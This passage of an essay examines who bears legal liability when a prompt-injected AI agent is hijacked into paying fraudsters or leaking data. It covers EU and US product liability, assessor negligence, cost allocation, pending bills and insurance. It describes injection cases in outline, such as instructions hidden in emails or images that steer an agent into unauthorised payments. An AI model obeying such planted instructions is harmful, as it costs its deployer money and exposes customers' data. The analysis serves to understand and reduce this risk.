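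Gross negligence can also override a contract's limit on liability. Delta Air Lines sued the security company CrowdStrike over a faulty software update that grounded thousands of flights in July 2024. Delta put its losses at more than $500 million, while CrowdStrike's lawyers said the contract limited its liability to less than $10 million. In May 2025 a Georgia judge let the gross negligence claim go forward, noting Delta's allegation that testing the update on a single computer would have revealed the error.

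That ruling decided only that Delta could pursue the claim, but it suggests which testing omissions are most dangerous for an agent's developer. Shipping a retrained model without any regression test looks much more like the conduct Delta alleged than failing to anticipate a new kind of injection does.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

Under product liability law, an injured person can claim compensation from a manufacturer without a contract with it and, in the EU, without proving negligence. EU Directive 2024/2853 applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states must write it into national law by then. A 1985 directive still covers earlier products.

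The new directive resolves an old dispute by treating software as a product, whether people install it or use it online. It covers AI systems but not free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must consider safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements. A manufacturer that controls a product's updates remains responsible for defects that those updates cause or that a missing security update leaves unfixed.

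Several rules favour the claimant. A manufacturer can't contract out of its liability to an injured person, and that liability isn't reduced if a hacker contributed to the damage. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as its test records. If the manufacturer refuses, the court will presume that the product was defective.

The wholesaler would still get nothing, because only natural persons can claim. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes professional data and property used only for professional purposes. Under its recitals, purely financial loss and breaches of privacy don't trigger liability by themselves, so the 300 customers have to rely on the GDPR unless the leak made someone ill.

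If the hijacked agent had instead deleted a customer's family photographs or unlocked a front door for a burglar, the owner could claim from the agent's developer, and also from the model supplier if a defect in the model caused the damage. The deployer would normally not be liable under the directive, since it only used the product. It could be liable as a manufacturer if it sells the agent under its own name, or substantially modifies it and puts the result into service. A company that retrains an agent on its own data and offers it to consumers should therefore check whether it has become a manufacturer.

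### Warnings and design in US law

In the US, product liability law varies by state, and courts are still deciding how far it applies to software. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother alleged that a chatbot had contributed to her son's suicide. A federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims about the app's design to proceed, including a claim that Google had supplied a component. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. Two months later, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing their apps and in failing to warn users.

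Both cases involved harm to a person. Under the economic loss rule, most states don't allow product liability claims for purely financial losses, so the wholesaler would again have to rely on its contract. The doctrines below matter more when a hijacked agent destroys property or controls something physical, such as a building's heating. They also show anyone writing a disclosure how courts think about warnings.

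A manufacturer can be liable for failing to warn of a foreseeable risk if a reasonable warning would have reduced the harm. Courts generally hold manufacturers to an expert's knowledge of their field, so a developer can't defend itself by saying it didn't know about a well-known technique such as hiding instructions in images.

The developer might reply that the deployer already knew about the risk. In *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008), a trained air-conditioning technician sued over toxic gas that formed when he worked on refrigerant lines. The California Supreme Court ruled that manufacturers need not warn sophisticated users about dangers those users know, or should know, from their training. This defence should cover the general danger of prompt injection, which a bank's security team knows about, but not a specific weakness that only the developer has measured. The team can't know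 from general training that a particular agent reveals suppliers' prices in 6% of tests.

A model supplier has another defence, because the maker of a component is generally liable for the finished product only if the component was itself defective, or if the maker substantially took part in integrating it and that caused the defect. A company that only sells access to a model has a good chance with this defence, but it is weaker for a supplier whose engineers helped choose the agent's tools and permissions. It is also uncertain whether susceptibility to injection is a defect in the model, since every current model is susceptible to some degree.

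Even a perfect warning may not protect the developer from liability. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of US law, prefers a reasonable safer design over a warning that "leaves a significant residuum of such risks". The EU directive's recitals also say that a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. If the developer could have shipped the agent with a €5,000 cap already in place, at almost no cost, a court applying this principle might find the design defective even though the disclosure told customers to set the cap themselves. If no safer design was available, the warning would protect the developer much more.

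### When an assessor has to pay

Suppose the developer had hired an outside firm to test the agent, and the firm reported no successful attacks in 300 scenarios. The firm's staff had left an email filter on during the tests. Customers don't get that filter, and the report didn't mention it. The wholesaler read the report and bought the agent. It has no contract with the testing firm, so its claim against the firm depends on rules that courts developed for accountants.

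In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), auditors approved the accounts of a rubber importer that was in fact insolvent, and gave it 32 copies to show to lenders and others. A lender relied on one of the copies and lost its money. New York's highest court refused to hold the auditors liable for negligence, fearing liability "for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". The court still left them open to fraud claims, which could include vouching for accounts they had no genuine basis to believe.

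Later courts allowed some negligence claims. In *Credit Alliance v. Arthur Andersen* (1985), the same court allowed them only if the accountants knew that a particular party would rely on their work for a particular purpose, and their own conduct linked them to that party. Many other states follow an earlier edition of the Restatement, which makes the author liable to a limited group that the author intends to inform or knows the client intends to inform. California adopted that approach for negligent misrepresentation in *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992).

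| How the wholesaler got the report | New York's test | The Restatement's test |
|---|---|---|
| It found the report on the developer's website | Claim very likely fails | Claim probably fails |
| The assessor knew the developer would send the report to a small group of buyers | Claim probably fails without direct contact | Claim may succeed |
| The assessor addressed the report to the wholesaler | Claim may succeed | Claim may succeed |

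A deployer that intends to rely on an outside assessment should ask the assessor for a reliance letter, which names the deployer as entitled to rely on the report. The assessor will probably charge for the letter and cap its own liability, so the letter may cost a small deployer more than it is worth.

Security testers have faced similar claims. The casino operator Affinity Gaming hired Trustwave after thieves stole customers' card data in 2013. According to Affinity's complaint, Trustwave reported that the breach was "contained", but a second firm later found that the attackers had remained active and that Trustwave had examined only a small part of the systems. Affinity sued in 2015 (*Affinity Gaming v. Trustwave*), and Trustwave denied the allegations. The case is known more for these allegations than for any ruling, and Affinity was Trustwave's client, so the case does not extend liability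 to third parties.

It is still a useful warning about wording. "Contained" described the whole network, but the investigation had allegedly covered only part of it. An assessor that calls an agent "hardened" takes the same risk unless it limits that claim to what it tested.

### Who ought to pay?

Current contracts place most of the loss on deployers, but that doesn't settle whether they should bear it. A second version of the wholesaler's case helps compare the alternatives. In it, the wholesaler provides every control, but a dishonest supplier whose bank details have passed the phone check hides instructions in an email and gets the agent to pay €5,000 for goods nobody ordered.

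The argument for making developers pay is that only they can retrain the agent, they see attacks across all their customers, and they can spread the cost through their prices. This is persuasive in the careful wholesaler's case, since the wholesaler had done everything asked of it and had no way of finding the weakness. In the original case, though, the developer would have to pay €40,000 because a customer ignored three instructions. Careful customers would pay higher prices to cover careless ones, and the developer might then refuse to let the agent make payments at all.

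Those who would hold deployers responsible point out that deployers choose the agent's permissions and profit from the savings, while a developer doesn't know whether its agent can spend €500 or €500,000. Making deployers bear the loss works well in the original case, because it gives the wholesaler a strong reason to set the cap, but it works badly for the careful wholesaler. If developers never pay, they have less reason to retrain their agents, and deployers can't easily reward safer developers by switching to them, because most developers publish no test results to compare.

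A third approach, developed by the legal scholar Guido Calabresi in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), places the loss on whoever could have avoided it more cheaply. The careful wholesaler would recover its €5,000 if the developer could have prevented the loss at a reasonable cost. The careless wholesaler would bear most or all of its €40,000, since one phone call would have prevented the loss. But the developer could have shipped the agent with a cap at almost no cost, so a court might make the developer share the €35,000 above the cap.

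The developer's test results give a rough idea of when retraining is worthwhile. With the €5,000 cap, they are consistent with an expected loss of up to €2,500 a year from 50 fraudulent emails. Without the cap, if each success costs €40,000, the upper limit rises to about €20,000. The cap therefore saves up to €17,500 a year and requires only the staff time needed to pay larger invoices by hand.

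Suppose retraining would cost the developer €500,000 and halve the attack success rate for a year, saving each customer with the cap about €1,250. Retraining would be worthwhile with 1,000 such customers, who would save €1.25 million in total, but not with 100, who would save only €125,000. These figures are based on worst plausible losses, so the true savings are probably smaller. The deployer's own precaution can therefore be the cheapest when only one company is considered, while an agent with many customers justifies precautions by both the developer and the deployers.

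The cheaper-avoider rule seems the fairest of the three for payments, but applying it case by case would be slow, and a lawsuit over a €5,000 loss would cost more than the loss itself. A contract can settle in advance who pays. In October 2015, the main card networks in the US began placing the cost of counterfeit-card fraud on the shop or the card issuer, whichever had not adopted chip technology. An agent's contract could similarly make the developer pay up to the cap if the deployer's logs show that every required control was on. The deployer would pay if a missing control caused the loss. The developer would also pay if it had changed the model without notice or concealed a known weakness.

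The 300 customers are not party to such a contract, and they shouldn't have to work out which company was at fault. It makes more sense for them to claim from the wholesaler, whom they know, and for the wholesaler to recover a share from the developer.

### Bills and rulings that would move the loss

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The 300 customers would probably count as third parties, but the wholesaler might not, since it chose to use the agent. A hijacked payment could be considered either an "unintended action" of the model or the fraudster's crime. A final bill should settle this, because otherwise a developer could be liable when its agent makes a mistake but not when an attacker exploits the agent.

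An earlier Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act of 2025, would treat AI systems as products under federal law. It would also bar developers from unreasonably limiting their liability in contracts with deployers. That could help the wholesaler more than the SAFE AI Act would, because the liability cap is the wholesaler's main obstacle.

Courts have let some claims proceed directly against developers. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant argued that Workday's screening software had discriminated against him. A federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that used it, and in May 2025 let the age discrimination claim proceed as a nationwide collective action. In March 2026 another federal judge in California temporarily barred Perplexity's browser agent from customers' password-protected Amazon accounts, finding that Perplexity probably needed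 Amazon's permission, not just the customer's. An appeals court then put that order on hold. Neither case involved a hijacked agent, but both suggest that a developer can't always leave responsibility for an agent's actions to its deployers or users.

### Does candour create evidence against its author?

Lawyers may advise a developer to leave out a sentence such as "We have fixed neither problem", because it proves that the developer knew about a weakness and sold the agent anyway. US evidence rules give the developer little protection. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence stops a claimant from using a repair made after an accident to prove negligence or a defect, but doesn't cover a statement made before the accident.

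Keeping quiet is risky too, because a court can often obtain the developer's internal test records. After a 2019 data breach at Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over an investigator's report that it had tried to keep confidential. If the records show that the developer hid a weakness from customers, the developer may lose the protection of its liability cap and face a fraud claim. A published disclosure also helps prove that the deployer knew the risk and the required control, which would be the developer's best argument against the careless wholesaler.

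Disclosure is riskiest for a developer that admits to a serious weakness it could have fixed cheaply. That developer should fix the weakness rather than remove the disclosure. The worry that disclosure increases liability is more reasonable for untested threats. A developer that lists ten gaps may look more negligent to a jury than a competitor that lists none, even if the competitor tested less.

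Lawmakers have proposed safe harbours to reduce this disincentive. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 would protect developers from lawsuits over errors their AI makes when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use it with clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a model card and the model's specification and keep them up to date. It would lose the protection if it acted recklessly or committed fraud. The law firm's clients would then have to claim against the firm, so the bill would encourage disclosure by transferring much of the loss to the deployer. A developer could qualify even if its model card contained very little about injection.

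A Texas law in force since January 2026 has a narrower defence, which lets a company avoid penalties if it discovers its own violation in certain ways. Testing, including adversarial testing, is enough by itself, while an internal review counts only if the company substantially complies with a recognised framework such as NIST's. Only the attorney general can enforce that law, so the defence doesn't affect a customer's lawsuit. Ohio has gone further for ordinary data breaches, and since 2018 has given companies that follow a recognised security framework a defence to some tort claims. Hengesbaugh sees a similar benefit in AI regulation, because a company that met a statutory standard could argue that it had fulfilled its duty to the people harmed.

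A better safe harbour for agents would protect the list of untested threats but still allow claims over the agent. Claimants could not prove negligence from the list alone, but they could use other evidence to show that a reasonable developer would have run the missing test. The protection would lapse if the developer had left out a gap it knew about. No such rule existed in December 2026, so a developer has to weigh the legal risk of disclosing a known gap against the risk of hiding it.

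### What insurance pays for

If nobody else has to pay, the wholesaler may turn to its insurer. General liability policies mostly cover injury, property damage and harms such as defamation, so they wouldn't replace the stolen money. Since January 2026, US insurers have also been able to add optional standard exclusions for generative AI, written by the data company Verisk, to these policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for professional and directors' liability policies. It would remove cover for almost any claim connected with the use of AI, including the customers' claims over the leak.

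Crime insurance is a better fit for the €40,000, but the payout depends on how the policy defines each type of fraud. In *Mississippi Silicon Holdings v. Axis* (2021), employees had sent about $1 million to a fraudster who emailed false bank details. The company's policy covered up to $1 million for computer fraud and $100,000 for fraud that deceived employees. A federal appeals court allowed only the $100,000 because the employees had knowingly approved the transfers.

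When an agent is hijacked, no employee approves the payment, so the wholesaler could argue that the larger limit applies. The insurer might reply that the wholesaler consented by authorising the agent to pay. It might also refuse to pay under the smaller limit, since many policies require the fraudster to deceive an employee and an agent is not one. A deployer could therefore be denied cover under both parts of the policy.

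Some insurers now sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering policies, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, that can pay when a system performs worse than expected. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, combines insurance for agents with audits against its own standard, AIUC-1.

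A policy of this kind needs a baseline, such as an attack success rate measured on a particular configuration, which a residual-risk disclosure can provide. The insurer may refuse to pay if the agent no longer matches that configuration or if a required control was off. The wholesaler in the original case would probably not meet these conditions either. Before giving an agent access to a bank account, a deployer should ask its insurer for written confirmation that the policy treats a payment by a hijacked agent as fraud, and for a list of the controls that must be on at the time of payment.
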